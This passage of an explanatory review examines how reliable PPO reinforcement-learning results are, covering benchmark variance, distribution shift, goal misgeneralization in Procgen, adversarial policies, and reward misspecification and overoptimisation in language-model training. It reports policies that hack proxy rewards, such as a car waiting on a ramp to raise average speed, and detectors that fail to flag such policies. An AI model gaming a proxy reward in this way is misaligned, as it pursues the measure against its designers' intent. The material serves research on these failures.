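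The three better codebases performed about equally overall but differed significantly on nine games. On Atlantis, Baselines scored 2.09 million and the others less than 0.95 million because Baselines allowed longer episodes. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit of 108,000 frames in all three, Baselines fell to 0.85 million and the difference disappeared. The same correction removed the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis, but not on the other six games. On Chopper Command, for example, Baselines still scored 914 while the other two scored over 5,500. Developers later found two more inconsistencies, in how the codebases handled time limits and clipped the critic, which may explain the remaining differences.

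Some of the nine differences may be due to chance. Hundal and colleagues tested each game at the 5 per cent level, which would produce about three false positives in 56 tests if the codebases were identical. Four differences, including those on Atlantis and Chopper Command, remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

The software that connects an algorithm to the games adds more variation. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 but not in two other common libraries. In tests with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, this setting greatly affected the score.

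Advice about settings may not carry over between codebases either. Hundal and colleagues repeated a widely cited tuning study of DDPG, another algorithm, in a different codebase, and two of the study's three recommended settings no longer had a clear advantage. Evidence that PPO works on a task is therefore strongest for the program and settings that produced it.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same program also differ when they use different random seeds. A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, which sets the initial weights and affects every action drawn from the policy. Small early differences lead to different data and then to different policies. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat, and each trained agent to one animal.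 One agent's score is weak evidence about the algorithm, just as one rat's time in a maze is weak evidence about the subspecies.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how unreliable benchmark scores are when they come from only a few runs. They ran five algorithms, none of them PPO, 100 times each on 26 Atari games with limited training, then drew smaller samples from the results. Most studies use 3 to 10 runs, but a reliable median across games needed 50 to 100. Even when two identical experiments had 100 runs each, their medians could differ by 20 per cent.

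Few groups can do so many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend better statistics for small samples. The *interquartile mean* discards the highest and lowest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. For a *bootstrap confidence interval*, researchers draw runs at random from the existing results, allowing duplicates, and calculate the average. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

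Bootstrap intervals can mislead when runs are few. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. When they weighted every task equally, intervals computed from small samples missed the true value too often unless each algorithm had at least 100 runs per task. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more runs per task unless one was clearly ahead. By that standard, the three runs per game in the 2017 Atari comparison are too few to establish a winner on most individual games.

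### Scores that depend on tuning

A published score usually comes from settings that suit the task. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) defines an algorithm's sensitivity as its average score with the best settings for each task minus its average score with the best single setting for all tasks. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on walking and 0.4 on swimming, and setting B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Using the better setting for each task gives an average of 0.95. Using either setting for both tasks gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

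In one study, researchers trained PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. They tested 625 combinations of four settings for each algorithm and robot, with 200 runs per combination, or over 4.3 million runs in total. The variants rescaled observations, advantages or the critic's targets, which many engineers do hoping to make PPO easier to tune. No variant clearly both improved the score and reduced sensitivity to the settings. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised the tuned score, but they also raised sensitivity, in two cases by more than the score. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found little effect from one of these three methods, so its benefit may depend on the rest of the program.

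A benchmark can make a variant look better than it will be for a team with little time for tuning. Adkins and colleagues found that the ranking of some variants changed with the number of settings they tuned for each task. For someone training a warehouse robot, where every trial may take days, the score with one or two tuned settings is more informative than the best score from 625 combinations.

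### One policy and the average policy

Papers usually report an average score over several training runs, but a company deploys one policy. It often trains several and keeps the one that scores highest in testing. This is sensible, but the chosen policy's test score will, on average, overstate its true performance, because luck in the test can help a policy get chosen.

Suppose training produces policies whose true scores, averaged over unlimited episodes, follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 6. A short test adds random error with a standard deviation of 8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10, and only 36 per cent of their variance comes from real differences between policies. On average, the true score of the policy with the highest measured score is therefore only 36 per cent as far above 100 as its measured score.

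| Policies trained | Expected test score of the winner | Expected true score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 108.5 | 103.0 |
| 5 | 111.6 | 104.2 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 105.5 |
| 20 | 118.7 | 106.7 |

Choosing the best of five policies gains about 4 points, but the gain appears to be nearly 12 points in the test. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes removes the 7-point error. Another team that trains a single policy with the same program should still expect a score of 100.

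Agarwal and colleagues found that some published studies compared an algorithm's highest score, reached during training or across runs, with other algorithms' final scores. In their tests, this error affected scores by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

Tuning on the test task introduces further selection, which can inflate the reported score. If 625 settings were all equally good and each had three runs with a standard deviation of 10, the best average would exceed the true one by about 18 points. With 200 runs per setting, as in Adkins and colleagues' study, the excess would be about 2 points. Even with more runs, the chosen settings may suit only the simulator used to select them. Standard benchmarks test a policy in the environment where it trained, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on unseen levels or real machines.

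Averages can also hide rare failures. A delivery robot's policy might score 100 in 99 of every 100 episodes and 0 in the other, when the robot falls. A slower policy might score 97 every time. The first policy has the higher average, 99 against 97, but the robot falls ten times in every thousand deliveries. Testing for such failures takes many episodes. A policy that fails 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 test episodes without a failure.

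Methods that make comparisons between algorithms more reliable can make occasional failures harder to see. The interquartile mean ignores the worst quarter of runs, so it may not reflect collapses in one run out of five. Adkins and colleagues excluded settings that diverged in more than 10 per cent of runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that had not diverged. A setting that diverged once in 20 runs could score as well as one that never did. Those choices suit a study of typical performance. For a deployment decision, the *performance profile* that Agarwal and colleagues recommend is more useful because it shows what share of runs exceeded each score, including the low ones.

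### Rankings or explanations

Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that the field has no agreed procedure for ranking algorithms from benchmark results. Nobody needs a program that plays Atari, so a paper that reports an improvement on Atari implicitly claims that the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which the paper does not name. Readers cannot check that claim and mostly ignore the numbers. Vinitsky thinks this is why PPO is still in use after almost a decade. Engineers know that it has worked in games, robotics and language models, and no benchmark table gives them as much confidence in a newer method.

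Research on PPO's variants supports the complaint. *A Unified Taxonomy and Empirical Review of Recent Proximal Policy Optimization Variants* (Manda and Madhu, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found typical reported gains of 15 to 44 per cent, but the studies' tasks and measures differed too much for the gains to be directly comparable. Vinitsky does not discuss a weakness in PPO's own record, which is that teams are more likely to publish successes than failures. A long list of successes therefore shows that PPO can work on many problems, but not how often it does. Castro adds that most successful real-world uses of reinforcement learning have needed a team of experts.

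Vinitsky's preferred remedy is to test algorithms on a very large number of fast simulated tasks and keep the changes that improve the overall ranking. This would reduce the influence of any one task, which can be large. When Castro compared DQN with a later algorithm, Rainbow, on different subsets of Atari games, the ranking changed dramatically with the subset. But Vinitsky acknowledges that the tasks would still be substitutes for the problems people care about, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that need a lot of experience, which include PPO.

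Jordan and colleagues doubt that reliable rankings are feasible and would rather use benchmarks for controlled experiments, which change one thing to find out why an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from a leading 2022 conference, 91 per cent compared performance and only 35 per cent included an experiment of this kind. Castro argues that benchmarks can serve this purpose, and that Atari remains useful for studying how algorithms behave even though higher scores there no longer mean much. Engstrom and colleagues provide a good example of a controlled experiment on benchmark tasks. They swapped the same additions between PPO and TRPO and found what had caused the improvement, although the Walker2d scores themselves have no practical use.

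This second approach is more helpful for deciding whether to deploy PPO, because it is easier to check whether a cause is present in a new setting than whether a ranking still holds there. It can also reveal weaknesses that an ordinary score misses. Jordan and colleagues trained a simple learning algorithm to find goals in a grid of four rooms and measured the quality of its policy in every position, not only at the usual start. Starting some episodes in rarely visited positions improved the policy across much more of the grid. Without such practice, a policy can earn a good return from the usual start and still act badly when something pushes it off its normal route.

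## What happens when conditions differ from training

A trained policy will eventually be used in conditions that its training did not include, such as a steeper ramp, a dirty camera or an opponent with an odd style. This difference between training and use is called a *distribution shift*. PPO's objective does not constrain the policy's behaviour in situations that never occurred in training, and only weakly constrains it in situations that occurred rarely.

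### An average over familiar situations

Suppose a delivery robot earns a return of 100 on an ordinary trip and −1,000 when a dog runs in front of it. If dogs appear in 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the average return is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9, which looks almost perfect. If the company then sends the robot to a park where dogs appear on 10 per cent of trips, the average falls to −10 because dogs are more common, even though the policy's weights are the same.

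More training may not solve the problem. Teaching the robot to handle dogs as well as it handles ordinary trips would raise the training average by 1.1 points, while a 2-point improvement on ordinary trips would raise it by almost 2. The robot also gets little practice with dogs. If an episode lasts 100 steps, a rollout of 2,048 steps contains about 20 episodes, and only about one rollout in 50 includes a dog. PPO discards that rollout after a few passes.

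If dogs never appear in training, the network's reaction to a dog has no effect on the objective. The network will still produce an action when the camera shows a dog, but that action is a by-product of weights fitted to other images. It may be sensible, perhaps because dogs look a little like children, but it was never tested in training.

### Changes that deployment itself introduces

Some shifts come from the way engineers deploy a policy, even if the outside world stays the same. Many PPO programs rescale each sensor reading before it enters the network:

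(reading − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The program updates the mean and standard deviation during training. In Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, these updates stop outside training mode, and the code clips extreme results to a fixed limit. Freezing the statistics makes sense because the network's weights suit inputs on the old scale. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, freezes statistics from a trained PPO model to keep the inputs consistent. If an engineer leaves the updates running, the same physical reading can produce a different input a week later, even though the weights haven't changed.

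Normalisation statistics frozen after training can exaggerate a change in a sensor that hardly varied in training. Suppose a motor's temperature in the simulator averaged 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a warm day the real motor reaches 35 °C, and the rescaled reading is 30, far beyond anything the network has processed. *PPO vs. SAC* (Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu, 2026) limits rescaled readings to 10 for a simulated two-armed space robot. With that limit, the network would receive the same input for every motor temperature above 25 °C. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes a related fault during training. One input, the strength of a muscle, had almost no variation, so PPO's normaliser divided by a number close to zero and the huge results saturated the network.

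Another mismatch arises because PPO trains a policy that samples its actions at random, but engineers often deploy only the mean action to avoid random jolts. Training with noise rewards behaviour that works despite the noise. A vehicle that sometimes swerves at random learns to keep well away from a ledge, and it will keep the same distance after the noise is gone, even if a closer route is faster. Removing the noise can also leave a robot stuck in a corner if it relied on random movements to get free during training.

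*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) proves that the cost can be substantial. There are problems in which the best policy under noise, once the noise is off, falls short of the best noise-free policy by at least

0.28 × L × √d × σ

where L limits how sharply the return can change, d is the number of action dimensions and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In such a problem, doubling the noise doubles this minimum loss. The theorem concerns worst cases, and the loss on an ordinary task may be much smaller. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested the switch on simulated swimming and hopping robots with two other policy gradient methods. The result depended on the amount of noise used in training, so it is safest to test the policy in the form in which it will run.

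*NFQ2.0* (2025) reports controllers that balanced a pole on a cart for several minutes without a mistake, but regularly let it fall within 20 seconds when about one action in 20 was random. These controllers were trained with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, so this sensitivity to random actions is not unique to PPO.

### Unseen levels of the same game

A program generates the levels of the 16 Procgen games, so researchers can use them to measure a mild shift precisely. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four runs per setting, and tested it on the full range of levels. The rules, graphics and level generator were the same in both training and testing.

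In almost every game, policies trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, enlarging the training set eventually improved scores on the training levels too, which is unusual in machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, with skills learned on easy levels helping on hard ones. Larger networks also did better on unseen levels.

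Another test used a fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game. Each episode started at level one, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games and appeared to make steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. A rising training curve can therefore reflect memorisation rather than skill.

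*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) argues that overfitting is only part of the problem. An agent trained on a limited set of conditions lacks information about how a new one works, even if it can see everything in front of it. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar building may face two doors, one of which leads out. If its policy always chose the left door in training, it may push against that door forever when it is locked. A better policy for new buildings would try the left door and then the right, but training rewards that behaviour only if some training buildings require it. A simple method based on several policies brought significant gains on Procgen, which suggests that PPO's usual training falls short of the performance achievable on unseen levels.

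### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

On an unfamiliar level, a policy may play badly, or it may keep its skills but use them for something its designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives several examples of the second kind of failure, produced with PPO in modified Procgen games.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Only the coin ever earned points, so the reward was correct throughout. But moving right and getting the coin had earned the same return on every training level, so PPO had no data to distinguish them.

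An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, which makes collection rates hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that did not seek the coin. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

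Other games produced different substitutes for the intended goal:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

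The agent never earned points for collecting keys. Collecting them helped it open chests when keys were scarce, but it kept doing so when half of the keys were useless.

A little variety in training can help a great deal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and the agent became much more likely to seek it. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in roughly 45 per cent of those levels, it loses less than 1 per cent of the average reward. PPO still learned from that difference over about 200 million training steps, so it can learn to handle some rare situations. This depends on whether they recur often enough and whether handling them conflicts with the common task. In CoinRun there is no conflict, because going to the coin does not reduce the reward on ordinary levels.

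The amount of variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk as greatest when the true and substitute goals differ on almost no training levels but on almost all levels in use. To reduce this risk, it proposes minimising the largest *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own, instead of maximising an average.

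PPO's policy and critic can also learn different substitutes for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from CoinRun and found that its predictions were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the policy went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic's output is therefore poor evidence of what the policy will do in a new situation.

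### Random noise and deliberate opponents

Sensors and motors introduce disturbances that don't change the task or the goal. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) added noise to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using three runs per setting. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the returns for PPO, which earned 5,751 without noise.

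| Where the noise was | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, in use only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, in use only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, in training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Adding noise of 0.10 to the sensor readings reduced the policy's return by 84 per cent, while adding noise of 0.10 to the actions reduced it by 34 per cent. The two disturbances are not equally strong, because sensor readings and motor commands have different scales. The last row compares policies that were trained differently but all tested without noise, and with only three runs the improvement could be chance. Gu and colleagues found that performance fell faster when training had not included the noise.

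Noise chosen to do harm lowers PPO's returns much more than random noise does. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports returns for ordinary PPO under several kinds of sensor disturbance. On HalfCheetah, the return was 5,917 without disturbance, 5,674 with uniform random noise and −128 under the most damaging attack. On the walking robot Walker2d, random noise made no clear difference, while the worst attack lowered the return from 3,895 to 540. Random noise can have a larger effect, as in the table above, depending on its size and form. A policy that passes a test with random noise may still have weaknesses that a deliberate search would find.

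An attacker can rarely alter a robot's sensor readings directly, but it can influence what the robot sees by moving in front of it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in games between simulated humanoids. Each victim was a policy with frozen weights that had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of its opponents. The attacker was a new policy, trained with PPO for 20 million steps against one victim. It had access only to the victim's actions, not its weights.

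In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell without being touched. To check that the blocker's appearance caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical reading in place of its opponent's true position.

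| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | At most 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | About 10% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal opponent, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversary. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's success, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also new to the runner and won less than 1 per cent of the time. In a penalty shootout, though, such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games, so some victims also coped badly with opponents that were merely unfamiliar.

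Retraining protected the runner from that adversary. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first, but by a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it. The retraining may therefore have removed the original weakness and left a more ordinary one. The attack was less effective in games between four-legged robots, where the victim observes fewer of its opponent's joints.

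Freezing the victim's weights makes this kind of attack easier, because the victim cannot adapt while the attacker practises. The attacker only needs to observe the victim's actions many times, so the method does not depend on how the victim was trained.

### Varying the simulator

Robot simulators are inaccurate, so developers usually train with *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's properties during training, for example by drawing a new friction, payload or motor strength for each episode. The policy has to work across the whole range, and developers hope the real robot will behave like one more variation.

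Training in randomized simulations has a good record. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which an object detector, trained only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A later method widened the ranges of random variation as the policy improved, and OpenAI used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

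*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen et al., 2021) provides some theoretical support for domain randomization. It models the simulator as a set of environments whose adjustable parameters represent unknown physical quantities such as friction. It bounds the difference in return between a policy trained across these environments and the best policy for the real system, and proves that under mild conditions the transfer can succeed without any real-world data. It also shows that giving the policy memory is important.

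A simple example shows why memory helps. Suppose a robot can run or walk carefully, and some simulated floors are icy.

| | Dry floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | −200 |
| Walk carefully | 70 | 60 |

If the robot cannot tell the floors apart in advance, it has to use one gait for both. With ice in half of the simulations, running averages −50 and walking 65, so training favours walking, and the robot scores 30 points less on dry floors than it would by running. With a policy that has memory, the robot could take a few steps, detect whether its feet slipped and then choose the right gait, averaging close to 80.

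Now suppose that only 5 per cent of the simulated floors are icy. Running averages 85 and walking 69.5, so a policy without memory learns to run, and it falls on ice even though ice was part of its training. In this example, walking becomes the better choice only when ice makes up more than about 10 per cent of the floors. Domain randomisation changes which situations PPO averages over, but PPO still optimises the average, so developers have to choose how often each condition appears as well as the limits of the range. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) found that this choice had a major effect on real-world performance.

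*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the method's assumption that the real world has a nonzero probability under the randomised distribution. This assumption fails if, for example, the simulated friction ranges from 0.5 to 1.0 and the real floor has a friction of 0.3. The policy has never trained on such a floor, and its good average performance within the simulated range does not limit how badly it may do outside it.

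A developer may also vary the wrong property. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) tests this by randomising a robot's mass during training and then changing the friction, or the reverse. Some differences do not correspond to any simulator setting. If the simulator does not model a stretching cable, no choice of mass and friction will reproduce one. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that because simulators are never perfect, a policy always has to work outside the conditions it trained on. On that view, the assumption that real conditions have a probability above zero in training is never strictly true, and success depends on the real system being close enough to the simulated ones.

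Even when the assumption holds, very few simulations may resemble the real robot. If ten properties vary independently and the real robot is in the most extreme tenth of the range for each, only one simulation in ten billion will resemble it in all ten.

Wider ranges reduce these risks but can make the policy overcautious. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that this caution is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. It also describes a four-legged robot for which varying the dynamics was not enough. The developers first had to model the motors more accurately, then randomise only what remained uncertain. Developers can also use real data to adjust the ranges, for example until the simulated movements match recorded ones.

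### Which failures belong to PPO

Most of the failures above would affect any policy that learned from the same experience.

| Failure | Cause | Which other methods share it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions count for little | Training maximises an average | Any method with that aim |
| Rare experience soon disappears | PPO discards each rollout | Methods that need fresh data, but not those that store experience |
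| Distorted sensor inputs | Frozen normalisation | Any policy that uses it |
| Mean action untested | Training with random actions | Most policy gradient methods |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | Training conditions do not separate the goals | Any method |
| Critic and policy disagree | Two networks learn separately | Other methods with a critic |
| Defeat by an odd opponent | A frozen policy with weaknesses | Any frozen policy |

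Discarding data is the most plausible way PPO's own design could make matters worse. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common alternative, stores past experience and keeps training on it. In the study of the two-armed space robot, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu let SAC store up to a million steps. A rare event can then contribute to many updates, whereas PPO makes a few passes over the batch containing it and then discards it.

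Their results at first seem to show that PPO is also more fragile than SAC. They trained each algorithm five times to reach pairs of targets, then tested it on targets in a 3 cm band at the edge of the robot's reach, which they had excluded from training. SAC's success rate fell from 78.6 to 68.6 per cent, or 87 per cent of its original level, while PPO's fell from 7.4 to 2.6 per cent, about a third of its original level.

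But PPO had hardly learned the task. Its success rates correspond to 37 and 13 successes in 500 attempts, and their confidence intervals overlap. SAC's success rate fell by more percentage points. The algorithms also had different networks and discount factors, and only PPO rescaled its inputs with statistics from the training targets, which could itself have hurt its performance at the edge. The experiment is good evidence that SAC was the better choice for this task as configured, but it does not show that PPO's update rule makes a competent policy more sensitive to new conditions.

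Other comparisons give mixed results. Gu and colleagues found that noise degraded both SAC and PPO. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested Atari agents on adversarially altered images. Every algorithm tested was vulnerable, but TRPO, PPO's predecessor, seemed more resistant than DQN.

Wibowo and colleagues compared PPO with DQN and A2C in a grid world whose rules changed after 250 episodes, with five runs each. All three kept learning after the change, so the test measured adaptation as well as initial robustness. PPO's robustness depended on what changed. Of the five changes tested separately, moving obstacles harmed PPO most, although they were the change DQN recovered from best. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, DQN and A2C dropped sharply, while PPO declined only a little and then nearly matched its results without the change.

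Researchers could isolate the algorithm's effect only if PPO and the algorithm it is compared with used the same network, input scaling and training conditions, and performed equally well before the shift. They would also need many runs, because policies with similar training scores can behave differently in new situations. Such experiments are rare partly because each algorithm works best with its own settings. Using the same settings for PPO and SAC, for example, handicaps at least one of them, while tuning them separately reintroduces the differences the experiment was meant to remove.

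## What happens when the reward is wrong

PPO's guarantees apply equally to good and badly chosen rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dirt it picks up, and the room contains 50 grams. Cleaning the room once earns 50 points. Repeatedly emptying the bin onto the floor and collecting the same dirt might earn 500, so training would favour it.

The weight of collected dirt is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the clean floor the designers want. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent failed only when the coin moved. With a faulty proxy, a policy can do badly even in the conditions it trained on, and better optimisation can make this more likely. Stable training gives the policy time to find and refine the trick with the bin, which it might never find if training collapsed early.

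### Step size and total distance

Clipping measures change from the policy that collected the latest batch, so its point of comparison moves along with the policy. Developers of language models often add a separate restraint, a penalty on KL divergence from a *reference policy* that stays fixed throughout training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project combined the two. The developers fine-tuned a language model on example answers, trained a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then ran PPO on a combined reward:

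reward-model score − w × log( π(answer) ÷ π_ref(answer) )

π_ref is the reference policy, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence from the reference policy. The textbook calls this penalty similar in spirit to PPO's trust region, but only the penalty measures distance from a fixed policy.

A policy can therefore travel very far in small steps. Take a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ. Moving its mean by some distance produces a KL divergence of

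distance² ÷ (2σ²)

An update of 0.01 nats, TRPO's usual limit, moves a Gaussian policy's mean by about 0.14σ. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved 14.1σ and the divergence from the starting policy is 100 nats, although the individual updates add up to only 1. The policy now chooses actions that the original would practically never have chosen. If each update had gone left or right at random, the expected divergence would be only 1 nat. A faulty reward tends to push the policy in one direction, because the same exploit scores well in every batch.

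Real training runs show similar drift. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models using PPO without a reference penalty, and the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They point out that PPO's limit on each update slows this growth but does not stop it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a run with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The reward rose briefly and then collapsed, while the divergence from the reference policy climbed steadily and the answers shrank to almost nothing. Setting a minimum answer length kept the divergence close to zero.

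The term "KL penalty" can mean a penalty on divergence from the policy that collected the data or from a reference policy. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the first kind, which keeps several passes over one batch from destabilizing training. Without it, errors increased during training on tasks with a single reward at the end. This penalty does not limit the policy's total drift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent recipes for language models omit the reference penalty altogether.

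### Sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks. They trained policies of different sizes on each faulty reward, then scored them on the true reward, which they had also defined.

| Task | Algorithm | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
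| Self-driving cars in traffic | PPO | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | PPO | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | SAC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game Riverraid | IMPALA, another policy gradient method | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All the sudden drops occurred under PPO, but the algorithms were trained on different tasks, so the comparison does not show that PPO is more prone to them.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other traffic, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp so that it never merged. If ten highway cars drive at 30 metres per second while one car waits, the average speed is 27.3 metres per second. If the car merges and all eleven slow to 25, the average is lower. On a 1,500-metre stretch, however,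 merging gives an average journey of 60 seconds, while a ten-minute wait on the ramp raises the average to about 105 seconds.

The COVID-19 proxy reward left out the political cost of restrictions, which the true reward included. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but incurred that political cost. Testing more of the simulated population, which gave the policy better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly without clearly changing the proxy.

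In most cases, the proxy and true rewards remained positively correlated across episodes, even for fully trained policies, so a designer who checked the correlation would have found it reassuring. Not every faulty proxy did harm. In Riverraid, agents with larger networks survived longer under a proxy that discouraged shooting, and this also raised the game score.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often a detector ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 89 per cent on a highway bottleneck task but 45 per cent on the COVID-19 task, and every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

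### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of decline in language models. Collecting enough human judgements for precise curves would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then used PPO to train a language model against each proxy. The gold model's scores for the language model's answers rose and then fell as training continued.

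Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For PPO, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back at its starting level once d is e times as large, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point, the trained model is worse than the untrained one by the gold standard.

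They compared PPO with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model's weights do not change. Here the curve was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with its own α and β, so the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of 5.9 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

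Best-of-n improved and overoptimised faster than PPO per unit of KL divergence. PPO's slower overoptimisation does not make it safer, because PPO uses far more divergence to raise the proxy score by the same amount. At equal proxy scores, PPO at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. A given KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

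Larger proxy models lowered β for PPO and left α about the same, so the gold score began to decline later. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. If developers retrain the reward model k times during training, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay constant.

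The reference penalty is widely used, but Gao and colleagues found that, whatever its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run that the penalty held at 50 nats would have about the same gold score as an unpenalised run passing through 50 nats, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, developers still have to know where the gold score peaks before they can choose the penalty's strength.

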